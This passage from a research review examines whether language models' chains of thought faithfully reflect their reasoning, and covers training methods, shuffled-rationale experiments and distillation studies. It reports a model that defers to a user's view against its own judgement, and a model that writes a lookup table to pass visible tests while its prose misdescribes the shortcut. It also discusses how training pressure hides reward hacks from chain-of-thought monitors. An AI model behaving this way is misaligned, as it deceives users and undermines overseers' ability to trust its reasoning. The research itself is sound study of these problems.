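In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which a husband had been saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it was just as deferential and again answered no, but its reasoning now showed the deference. It wrote that it would normally answer yes but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

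The few false alarms and the success on unfamiliar cues suggest that the model has learned to report what influenced it, rather than only to write a sentence of this kind when it sees a cue. So do the results for a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, whose G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions after training on MMLU alone.

The G-mean rose much less for cues that argue *against* an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. It went from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that argue for an answer. Yet the cues against an answer changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often, 18% of the time compared with 22%. Hase and Potts suspect that the model handles negation poorly. Whatever the cause, a general ability to report influences should not depend so heavily on whether the influence is for or against an answer.

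The second form of the method is a harder test because it has no planted cue. A language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept only pairs on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the right answer, which forced the simulator to rely on the chain. The chain's contribution to the simulator's accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on the logic questions, and from 1.5 to 3 on one set of ethics questions. On another ethics set and on law, predictions improved only because the answers became more predictable, and on MMLU they didn't improve. Training on cues didn't help with these questions, and training on these questions didn't help with cues. The large gains are therefore specific to cues, while most real questions are more like those in the second form.

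*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a closely related reward that does not use a simulator. It uses GRPO to reward explanations that mention a factor if and only if changing that factor changes the decision.

### Routing information through the chain

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps the ordinary outcome reward and changes how the model learns from it. The starting point is that an answer can draw on the question in two ways. Information can pass from the question into the chain and from there to the answer, or it can go straight to the answer through *attention*, the mechanism that lets each token use earlier ones. With P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, the paper sets three requirements:

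- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low, so the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) is near 0, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the chain is known.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A hint that affects the answer without appearing in the chain violates completeness.

The researchers tried four changes to GRPO's update step. The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the program computes the update. The *gradient mask* keeps that attention but prevents learning through it. *CoT Gradient* lets only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to parameter changes. *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes shortcuts from the prompt less reliable.

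They first tested a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the hinted arithmetic problems, where ordinary training had led to models copying wrong hints more often but rarely mentioning them. All four changes made the model mention hints much more often. CoT Gradient also made it much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

Mentioning a hint is not the same as using the mention, so they altered the hint's value in either the prompt or the chain and compared how far each edit shifted the answer:

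(|KL_chain| − |KL_prompt|) / (|KL_chain| + |KL_prompt|)

KL measures the shift in answer probabilities. A positive score means that the copy of the hint in the chain has the larger effect on them. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient. This is better evidence than a count of mentions because it shows that the answers came to depend on the content of the chain.

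In the next experiment, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing visible tests. Under every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests by writing a table of the expected outputs, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. It almost never revealed the table in its reasoning with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it revealed it much more often with the other three changes.

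This result is less impressive than it sounds because the main measure checks whether the table's code appears in the chain. In the printed examples, the model makes generic remarks about empty inputs, introduces a "corrected version", and then writes out the code with the table in it. Anyone reading the code would see the shortcut, but the model's prose still misdescribes it. Scoring explicit disclosure with a judge model gave the same ranking of methods, which is somewhat reassuring.

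The last experiment tested transfer by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics without hints, then testing it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy without hints, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often. But as training went on, the model trained the ordinary way became less likely to mention the hints it followed, while the CoT Gradient model included the hint's value in about 90% of cases when it followed one. This transfer is broader than any Hase and Potts found, because the training contained no cues.

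*CASE* (2026) applies a similar idea when the model answers. It fine-tunes the model on altered chains, then blocks direct attention from the instruction to the answer.

### Chains that other models can continue

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, treat faithfulness as something that other models can check. If a chain really leads to its answer, a similarly capable model should be able to pick it up partway and arrive at the same place. In their method, REMUL, a speaker model writes a chain and an answer. The program cuts the chain at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives each piece, along with the question, to three listener models from different families. The reward is the number of the nine continuations that end in the speaker's answer a:

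r = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

where aᵢⱼ is listener i's answer from piece j. A wrong answer earns all nine points if every listener also reaches it.

Adding a reward for correct answers to this sum worked badly because the correctness reward stopped improving. REMUL instead trains on the listener reward alone, then fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on correct answers. The second stage computes its loss only on the answer tokens, so it does not directly train the wording of the chain.

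Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two models with about 14 billion parameters on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four harder benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average scores across the four benchmarks. Hint use is the percentage score from the planted-hint test, and the last two columns are areas over the curve for the truncation and inserted-mistake tests. Higher is better on all three measures.

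| Training | Accuracy | Hint use | Truncation | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Listeners only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Hint use only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |

Training on the listeners alone improved all three faithfulness measures but lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. REMUL kept more than half of each improvement and was more accurate than the untrained model, though a point less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers. Phi-4, the other speaker, had similar results for accuracy and hint use.

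For the two dependence scores, Sivakumaran and colleagues counted how often the truncated chain gave the correct answer, whereas Lanham and colleagues counted how often it gave the model's own answer. A model can therefore get a higher score by being wrong more often. This may explain part of the improvement from training on the listeners alone, where accuracy fell, but it can't explain REMUL's improvement, because REMUL's accuracy rose.

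A listener's agreement shows only that the chain is enough for the listener to reach the same answer. The speaker may have reached its answer some other way, and on an easy question a listener may ignore the chain and solve the problem itself. The rise in the mistake scores is more persuasive, since those scores come from altering the speaker's own chain and checking the speaker's answers. The mix of listeners also mattered. With one randomly chosen listener instead of three, accuracy and hint use on the hardest benchmark fell slightly below the untrained model's.

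REMUL also made the chains more direct. On that benchmark, expressions such as "wait" and "hold on" fell from 4.37 to 3.70 per chain. Sivakumaran and colleagues treat this as an advantage of the method, but a chain without false starts is more faithful only if the model's computation had no false starts either.

### Predicting each step from its premises

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, test the links between steps. A capable language model first maps which steps support which. In the lamp problem, "25% of 40 is 10" supports "40 plus 10 is 50", but a stray remark that June has 30 days does not. If hiding the remark changes the probability that the model gives to the last step, the model was relying on something that its reasoning doesn't present as a reason. Their score is the share of such reliance:

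unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ is the model's dependence on earlier steps outside the stated support, and D₂ is its dependence on the supporting steps.

This score is expensive to compute, so they train on a cheaper objective. In *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, a model answers each problem, the program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. The faithfulness-aware version maximizes

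(1 − α) log p_all(τ) + α log p_support(τ)

where τ is a retained response and α is between 0 and 1. For p_all, each step can draw on everything before it. For p_support, it can draw only on the question and its supporting steps, so the model practises deriving each step from its premises.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's results, in percentages, on two sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the method in the last row also removes steps that don't lead to the answer.

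| Training | MATH, unfaithfulness | MATH, accuracy | Omni-MATH-2, unfaithfulness | Omni-MATH-2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26 | 75.7 | 22.05 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary rejection sampling | 19.77 | 78.2 | 22.10 | 35.9 |
| Faithfulness-aware | 19.66 | 78.5 | 21.83 | 35.9 |
| Faithfulness-aware, steps removed | 18.25 | 78.8 | 20.85 | 35.9 |

The new objective alone reduced unfaithfulness by 0.11 and 0.27 points compared with ordinary rejection sampling. The standard errors are about 0.6 to 0.7 points, so neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Removing steps helped more, but on MATH the model was still less faithful than before any training. Liu and colleagues call the improvement modest.

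The score also misses some unfaithful reasoning. When a larger Qwen model was given the answer to each MATH problem and told not to mention this, unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.14% to 5.01%, but the whole-chain score in the table did not rise. Every probability in the method also assumes access to the full question. If a model answered straight from the question, like the chart model that gets 11 from the image, its answer would not depend on any earlier steps, and the score would not penalize it.

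### When measures of faithfulness disagree

All these methods reward or encourage a proxy for faithfulness, and one proxy can improve while another gets worse. The clearest case is in the last row of the REMUL table, where training directly on hint use raised that score by 12.6 points, but both measures of dependence fell below the untrained model's. The model became better at naming hints while relying less on its written reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that this training treats one symptom of unfaithfulness.

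Training REMUL on FOLIO, one of the four benchmarks, produced a similar split. Accuracy on FOLIO reached 83.0%, compared with 77.3% for REMUL with its usual training questions. Relative to the untrained model, the truncation score rose slightly, from 0.284 to 0.292, but hint use fell from 63.0% to 61.3%.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports two measures that rank a pair of models differently. On difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%. But the DeepSeek model scored higher on one measure of necessity, the shift in the answer's probabilities when the reasoning chain is hidden. The paper treats this as a flaw in the necessity measure. It may be one, but the paper also says that its three properties are logically independent, and acknowledging a hint has more to do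 with completeness than necessity, so a model could mention every hint and still not need its chain.

Direct rewards can still be worthwhile, but because of these disagreements, an improvement on the rewarded measure is weak evidence of faithfulness in general. The most useful results come from tests not used in training. REMUL rewards agreement among listeners and, on average, also improves three other measures. Hase and Potts mostly measure success with the same kind of prediction that they reward, although testing on unfamiliar cues strengthens their evidence.

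Rewarding faithfulness directly lowers accuracy, but the loss looks manageable. In Hase and Potts's experiments, accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points with no reward for correct answers, and they expect that adding one would recover the loss. Faithfulness and accuracy will probably still conflict on easy questions, because a model that doesn't need its reasoning steps gains nothing from depending on them, and a mistake in one can lead it to a wrong answer.

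### Leaving the chain unrewarded

Other researchers would rather not reward the chain at all. They fear that any reward for what it says teaches the model to write for its reader, which would reduce *monitorability*, how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that monitorability may be fragile and urges developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes supporting evidence from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small run that put training pressure on the chain, the share of reward hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This evidence is stronger against rewarding chains for how they look, as similarity rewards do,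 than against rewarding disclosure.

But leaving the chain alone may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in its chain. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architectural changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) argues for intervening instead. Bakker and Anwar reward chains for carrying information about the model's own output, with no monitor in the training loop, and report that this improved monitorability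 in all three models whose chains had earlier become less informative.

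## Does the content of the reference matter, or only its form?

Researchers can test whether content matters by shuffling the rationales, so that each question comes with reasoning about a different question. The vocabulary, layout and length stay the same, but the reasoning no longer helps answer the question. If a model learns as much from the shuffled rationales as from the originals, it does not seem to be learning from their content. Several groups have run versions of this test, almost all with supervised fine-tuning instead of a similarity reward.

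Most of these experiments measure answer accuracy, but two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A model trained on sound rationales might use the reasoning it learned to write, while one trained on unsound rationales might learn to ignore the reasoning it writes. Equal accuracy therefore shows that a model can reach that accuracy without sound rationales, but not that a model trained on sound rationales ignores their content.

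### Mazes with the wrong reasoning attached

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran the cleanest version. They trained small models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The reasoning came from A\*, a standard search algorithm, which keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

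f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A program wrote one line each time the search added a cell to the list or finished with one. Those lines made up the chain of thought, and the path was the answer.

Because A\* follows exact rules, a checker can verify every line. The whole chain is invalid if it contains a single illegal move, such as entering a wall, or if its final path differs from the one the search found.

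The training sets contained 500,000 mazes with correct paths. One set paired each maze with its own A\* chain, and another paired each maze with the chain from an unrelated maze. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO. The table shows results on new mazes of the same type as in training. "Valid" is the percentage of correct paths that came with a valid chain.

| Mazes | Chains in training | Correct | Valid | Correct after GRPO | Valid after GRPO |
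|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| Without loops | Own | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Random walls | Own | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

Chains about the wrong maze raised accuracy from 10% to 83.3%, slightly more than the right chains did. On random walls, they beat the right chains by 33 points. The swapped chains can't have helped by describing how to solve the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt, which can make a problem easier for the model even if it means nothing to a reader.

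But the models trained on the right chains did learn their content. They wrote a valid search and a correct path for about 78% of unfamiliar loop-free mazes, which a model can't do by copying a layout. The experiment shows only that high accuracy doesn't require learning this content.

That learning also transferred poorly to harder mazes. In a smaller experiment with loop-free mazes, 87.9% of correct paths came with valid chains when the mazes were as hard as those in training, compared with 51.8% on the hardest mazes. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

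When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the chains, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapped share grew. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But the early fall suggests that the model relied on its chains while they were mostly correct, because a few bad chains should have had little effect on a model that ignored them. Mixed data may also be harder to learn, which could explain the fall instead.

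The GRPO results cast doubt on the idea that rewarding correct answers strengthens a model's use of the accurate steps it has learned to write. On mazes with random walls, GRPO raised accuracy by 33 points while the share of valid chains fell by almost half. On mazes without loops the chains stayed valid, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always erode them, but it doesn't reliably preserve them.

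Validity measures whether a chain's steps are correct, not whether the chain is faithful. A single error in hundreds of lines makes a chain invalid even if the model used the rest, and a model could write a perfect search but find its path some other way. Only the swapped chains are strong evidence of unfaithfulness, because a search of a different maze can't explain the model's path.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

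Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tried something similar with pretrained models and questions in ordinary language. A correct rationale classified the question and then quoted the fact needed to answer it. For a question about where else someone worked while employed at a certain university, it would identify the relation as "during" and quote the line about the other job. An incorrect rationale gave the wrong relation and quoted an irrelevant line. In the training data, both were followed by the right answer.

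They used three question sets: CoTemp, which asks about events that overlap in time; MARCO, which comes from real web searches; and bAbI, which contains simple reasoning exercises. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning.

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
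| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect reasoning gave lower accuracy than training on correct reasoning in four of the seven rows, by as much as eight points for Llama on bAbI, and higher accuracy in the other three. The first column matters more, because training on answers alone beat training on correct reasoning in five of the seven rows. If a model does just as well with no rationale, the task is a poor test of whether a rationale's content matters.

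Written reasoning helped a great deal only for Qwen on MARCO. Correct rationales added 22.9 points and incorrect ones added 16.9, so about three quarters of the benefit did not require the right content. That estimate is uncertain, because the model trained on irrelevant passages cited the relevant passage 52.5% of the time, more often than the model trained on correct ones. Either the scoring was lenient or the incorrect rationales were less wrong than intended.

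Bhambri and colleagues report that correct reasoning led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. That figure combines how often the reasoning was right with how often a right answer followed. On bAbI, 22.6% of responses had a right answer with right reasoning, and 71.5% had a right answer with wrong reasoning. The models had learned the answers much better than the rationales, since they quoted the right facts only about a quarter of the time. Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant link between correct reasoning and correct answers, but they tested models trained on incorrect reasoning, where one would not expect a link.

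They also asked four groups of 25 people to rate rationales on a five-point scale, with each group seeing a different kind. The short rule-based rationales scored 4.86 for helping readers understand the model's conclusion, while DeepSeek R1's long chains scored 3.31. Readers rated the mental demand of R1's chains at 4.65 and that of the rule-based rationales at 2.31. Yet fine-tuning on R1's chains produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models tested, and the rule-based rationales did worst overall. The ratings measure plausibility, and together with the accuracy results they suggest that a reference chosen because people find it clear may be a poor one to train on.

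### Flawed solutions from a competent model

In both of those experiments, the wrong reasoning ended in a right answer, so a model could learn from the answers and ignore the rest. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* by training on solutions with wrong final answers. They studied *distillation*, in which one model learns from text written by another, usually stronger, model.

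A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. About 22,000 were right and 26,000 wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned separate models on the two sets. One model averaged 19.1% on five mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, 42.8% after fine-tuning on right solutions, and 43.2% after fine-tuning on wrong ones. Across four models and two training objectives, training on wrong solutions gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on right ones, and 94.7% of the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B under the standard objective kept the least, about 79% of the improvement.

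The models even improved on the problems they had learned to answer wrongly. One model's accuracy on those problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, while its counterpart trained on correct solutions reached 36.4%. In another experiment, models trained only on problems they could already solve gained about as much as models trained on a random selection of problems.

From this, Yu, Liang and colleagues propose the *Behavioral Hypothesis* that distillation works mainly by teaching a model to organize what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning, and much less by teaching it facts about particular problems.

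The evidence supports this for small errors. In their printed example, the problem is to find the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. The flawed solution numbers the terms from 2 instead of 1, and so gets 503/2 instead of 502. The rest of the solution is sound, including the observation that nearly all the terms cancel. A student that learns from it learns a good method with one wrong number. The researchers acknowledge that many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning that is wrong throughout.

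*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written reasoning chains with wrong answers can beat fine-tuning on human-written ones, and attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the student would write itself. A correct reference from a human tutor may therefore teach less than a flawed one from a related model.

### Correct references that do harm

The content of the reference matters, because correct rationales of similar length do not all work about equally well. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In one, the model saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the answer and was asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only solutions with correct answers and fine-tuned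 Qwen3-8B on each set.

The student trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, almost the same as before training. The student trained on solutions written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. On harder problems from AIME, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Shortening the ordinary solutions to match the length of the others made no difference, so length doesn't explain the gap.

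Most of the harm came from the instruction to reason towards the answer, rather than from merely seeing the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. The worst solutions stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. Students trained on these scored 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for students trained on the rest.

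The students picked up the habit too. On new problems with no answer provided, the harmed student stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. This is what after-the-fact reasoning would look like, though it doesn't prove that the harmed student settled on its answers early.

Reference rationales for similarity rewards often come from the same kind of prompt, as in the chart and sound experiments. The prompts in those experiments also asked for analysis or ordered steps, which may have limited the damage. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, so the risk is probably greatest where the model has to derive an answer instead of picking one.

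The order of steps matters as well. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, wanted to publish a model's reasoning in a form that readers could follow but competitors couldn't use for training. They removed self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the working that supported it. Readers judged the rewritten chains about as informative as the originals.

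Student models learned much less from the rewritten reasoning chains than from the originals. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.2% on the 2024 AIME after training on the original chains and 46.9% after training on the rewritten ones. A 14-billion-parameter model's average score over four benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 49.8%.

This is probably because a model writes from left to right. If it has to write the conclusion before the proof, it must work out the conclusion internally, and the proof comes too late to help, although a person could easily read them in that order. This suggests that the students trained on the original chains benefited from their written steps. However, Ding and colleagues tested both changes together, so reordering may account for only part of the loss.

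Their result also exposes a weakness in embedding rewards. The rewritten chains had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 to the originals, which is 0.975 on Sinha and colleagues' rescaled measure, where a perfect copy scores 1. The encoders differ, so the exact figure might not carry over, but a change that lowered students' scores by 6 to 11 points on average would barely affect such a reward.

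### Surface style and useful structure

In these experiments, "form" includes both surface style and useful structure. *Surface style* is what a writer could change without affecting the reasoning, such as tone, headings, numbered steps, or the word "wait". *Useful structure* is the arrangement of the work, which includes doing the calculation before stating the result, splitting a problem into parts, checking a step, and going back when a check fails. Copying only surface style teaches a model nothing about solving problems, but a model that learns to check its work and correct mistakes has gained an ability, even if it learned this by imitation.

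The swapped mazes and the flawed mathematics solutions both kept their structure, so neither can show that models copy only style. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separated style from structure more directly. Training on incorrect samples or removing reasoning keywords had little effect on accuracy, but structure was critical. According to Ding and colleagues, the structural tests included shuffling steps, deleting them and inserting irrelevant ones. If the student model had learned only a style, removing the typical words should have hurt accuracy more than disturbing the order.

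Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, studied this question by banning words after training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek R1's solutions to 920 old AIME problems, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three models trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning alone, on thousands of problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%.

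The fine-tuned model wrote much like R1, with many uses of "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". When the researchers stopped it from producing such words, its score fell to 50.3%, which was still above its score before fine-tuning. This suggests that the words contributed to the model's performance, but that its improvement did not depend entirely on them.

Instead, the model found other ways to express the same moves, sometimes switching to Chinese to question its approach or suggest a better one. By GPT-4o's count, attempts at a new approach fell from 7.9 to 4.4 per response, and reflections on progress or errors fell from 7.6 to 4.6. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a vocabulary, but weaker evidence that each check was real, since GPT-4o counted only what was written and the ban may also have lowered accuracy by making the writing awkward.

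Models can imitate checking without making progress. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe small distilled models that kept reconsidering their reasoning. One model, asked to describe a computer science degree without using either word, moved from "Wait" to "Alternatively" to "I should also consider" and never answered. Another repeated the same phrase about seating positions until it reached its length limit. Yin and colleagues call this "formalistic long-time thinking", in which a small model reproduces a large model's reasoning patterns without absorbing their logic.

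The length of the training examples affected how often models gave ineffective responses. Yin and colleagues trained models to prefer correct chains over incorrect ones, using long, medium or short chains. On MATH problems, ineffective responses fell from 28.4% with long chains to 16.2% with short ones. On instructions in Chinese, they fell from 32.3% to 1.9%. But on AIME they rose from 51.7% to 60%, possibly because harder problems need longer chains.

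In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for a failure that is harder to notice than endless reconsideration. The first Chinese idiom in the title refers to someone who copies the way people walk in Handan and forgets how to walk normally, and the second to a student who surpasses the teacher. They compared six distilled models with DeepSeek R1, which had supplied their training text, and with six similar models that hadn't been distilled.

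The researchers measured whether a model writes more on problems that take people longer. The correlation between chain length and human reaction time was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the models without distillation and 0.34 for the distilled ones. So the distilled models wrote long chains, as R1 did, but were worse at matching length to difficulty. The researchers conclude that distillation produces mimicry.

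The data don't support a claim this strong. The distilled models were also more accurate, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7%, and on syllogisms they improved from 83.9% to 96.4%. A model could depend on every line it writes and still struggle with different problems than people do. Hu, Peng and colleagues also report that distillation multiplies length by about 2.44 whatever the difficulty. But they calculated that factor from each model's average tokens per correct answer, so it is little help in judging how length varies from one problem to the next. They did find that the models failed to copy one useful habit, adjusting effort to difficulty, though they had copied others successfully.

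### From fine-tuning to similarity rewards

How much of this applies when the reference supplies a reward instead of a text to copy? It helps to split the score. For a chain t written in answer to question q, with reference r_q:

s(t, r_q) = s̄(t) + [s(t, r_q) − s̄(t)]

Here s̄(t) is the chain's average similarity to all the references in the training set. A model can earn this part through tone, layout and general subject matter, because it doesn't depend on which reference belongs to the question. The part in brackets is the extra similarity to the question's own reference. If a chain scores 0.90 against its own reference and averages 0.82 across all of them, only 0.08 of its score is specific to the question. Shuffling the references would remove that 0.08, on average, and leave the rest.

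In one respect, the fine-tuning results apply even more strongly to similarity rewards. Fine-tuning trains a model on every number in a rationale, yet students gained almost as much from solutions with wrong numbers as from correct ones. A similarity reward gives only one score for the whole rationale, and a wrong number may barely change it. When such a reward raises accuracy, there is even less reason to assume that the content of the references was responsible, which makes Kansal and Jha's charge of "aesthetic mimicry" more plausible.

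In another respect, the fine-tuning results may not carry over to reinforcement learning at all. In the maze and question-answering experiments, a right answer directly followed wrong reasoning thousands of times, which teaches a model to disregard what it has just written. Reinforcement learning doesn't force that pairing, because the model writes its own reasoning and answer. If it copies wrong steps from the reference and relies on them, it loses the reward for a correct answer. Wrong references should therefore do more damage than in fine-tuning, unless the model learns to earn a high similarity score with text it doesn't use to reach its answer.

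The two methods can produce different results from the same material. In Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, fine-tuning on expert solutions lowered accuracy, while rewarding similarity to the steps in those solutions raised it. Hu, Peng and colleagues also suggest using a teacher's reasoning chains to guide reinforcement learning rather than having the model copy them, but they didn't test this.

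Reinforcement learning also seems more sensitive to bad data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance fell by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong answer labels grew. A model trained entirely on wrong labels did worse than one rewarded only for using the right format. The comparison is indirect because the wrong labels were answers rather than rationales. A similarity reward could be tested in a similar way, by training one model with the right references, one with shuffled references and one with a reward for format alone. If the right references improved accuracy no more than the shuffled ones did, their content would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

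## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model was taught to write?

To test whether the model uses the chain of thought it has learned to write, an experimenter has to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. Shuffling the references would show only whether their content improves accuracy.

A literature search found no such test of a model trained with a similarity reward. Pappone and colleagues cite work that treats faithfulness as a causal question, but they compared their own rewards by answer accuracy and judges' preferences. The nearest evidence comes from models that learned to write rationales in other ways, mostly by fine-tuning.

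### From human explanations to self-rationalizing models

Researchers were training models on human explanations well before chains of thought became common. The best-known collection, e-SNLI, dates from 2018. Each item has two sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote explanations of the right labels, averaging about 12 tokens, for more than 549,000 training items. A second collection, CoS-E, contains human explanations for commonsense questions.

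Some early systems used one model to choose the label and another to explain it. *Self-rationalizing* models do both. *FRAME* (2022) describes a common type, built on Google's T5 language model, that writes the label before the rationale. A rationale written in that order can't have influenced the label, and can at most reflect the internal process that produced the label.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) tested T5 models for this weaker link in two ways. One test added noise to the input and checked whether the labels and rationales started to fail at the same noise level. The other checked whether the input words that mattered most for the label also mattered for the rationale. The models did fairly well on both, so their labels and rationales were associated. Association is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient, because two outputs can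 depend on the same words without either explaining the other.

Later models wrote the rationale first, so it could affect the answer. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small T5 model on rationales from GPT-3, then rewarded it for right answers and for rationales that made sense, avoided repetition and supported the right answer. None of the three rationale rewards depends on the model's own answer.

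On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, most annotators preferred only the new rationale in 83% of cases, and accuracy rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. But the rationales' support for the right answer, measured by how much they raise the probability that a second model gives to it, rose only from −0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### A student that could do without its rationales

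*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether the answer depends on the rationale. It fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, the student, to write a rationale and then an answer. It then replaced half the tokens in the student's own rationales at random and measured how much accuracy fell.

They suspected two causes of unfaithfulness. The first was bad training material. Of 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for known answers, 42 added no information to the question and 37 didn't justify the answer. The second was that the student could learn a shortcut from question to answer and treat writing the rationale as a separate task.

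To improve the material, they changed how the teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model, chose each token t of a rationale. Ordinary decoding picks the most probable token given the right answer a\*. Their *contrastive decoding* picks the token with the highest value of

P(t | a\*) + log [P(t | a\*) / P(t | a′)]

where a′ is a wrong answer or a blank. The second term favours tokens that become more likely because of the right answer. Asked why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher had ordinarily written that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. With the new rule, it wrote that a person with back pain would be unable to pick them.

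To block the shortcut, they had the teacher write a rationale r′ for a wrong answer a′, and trained the student to give that wrong answer after reading it:

L = −log P(r, a\* | q) − log P(a′ | q, r′)

The student therefore saw the same question q with two different answers, and could choose between them only by using the rationale. For example, it should answer that jackrabbits fear the European wildcat if the rationale states that the wildcat hunts them, and that they don't if the rationale states that it doesn't. A tag marked each example as factual or counterfactual.

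The table shows results on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options each. "Predictability" is how much a rationale improves another model's predictions of the student's answers, in percentage points.
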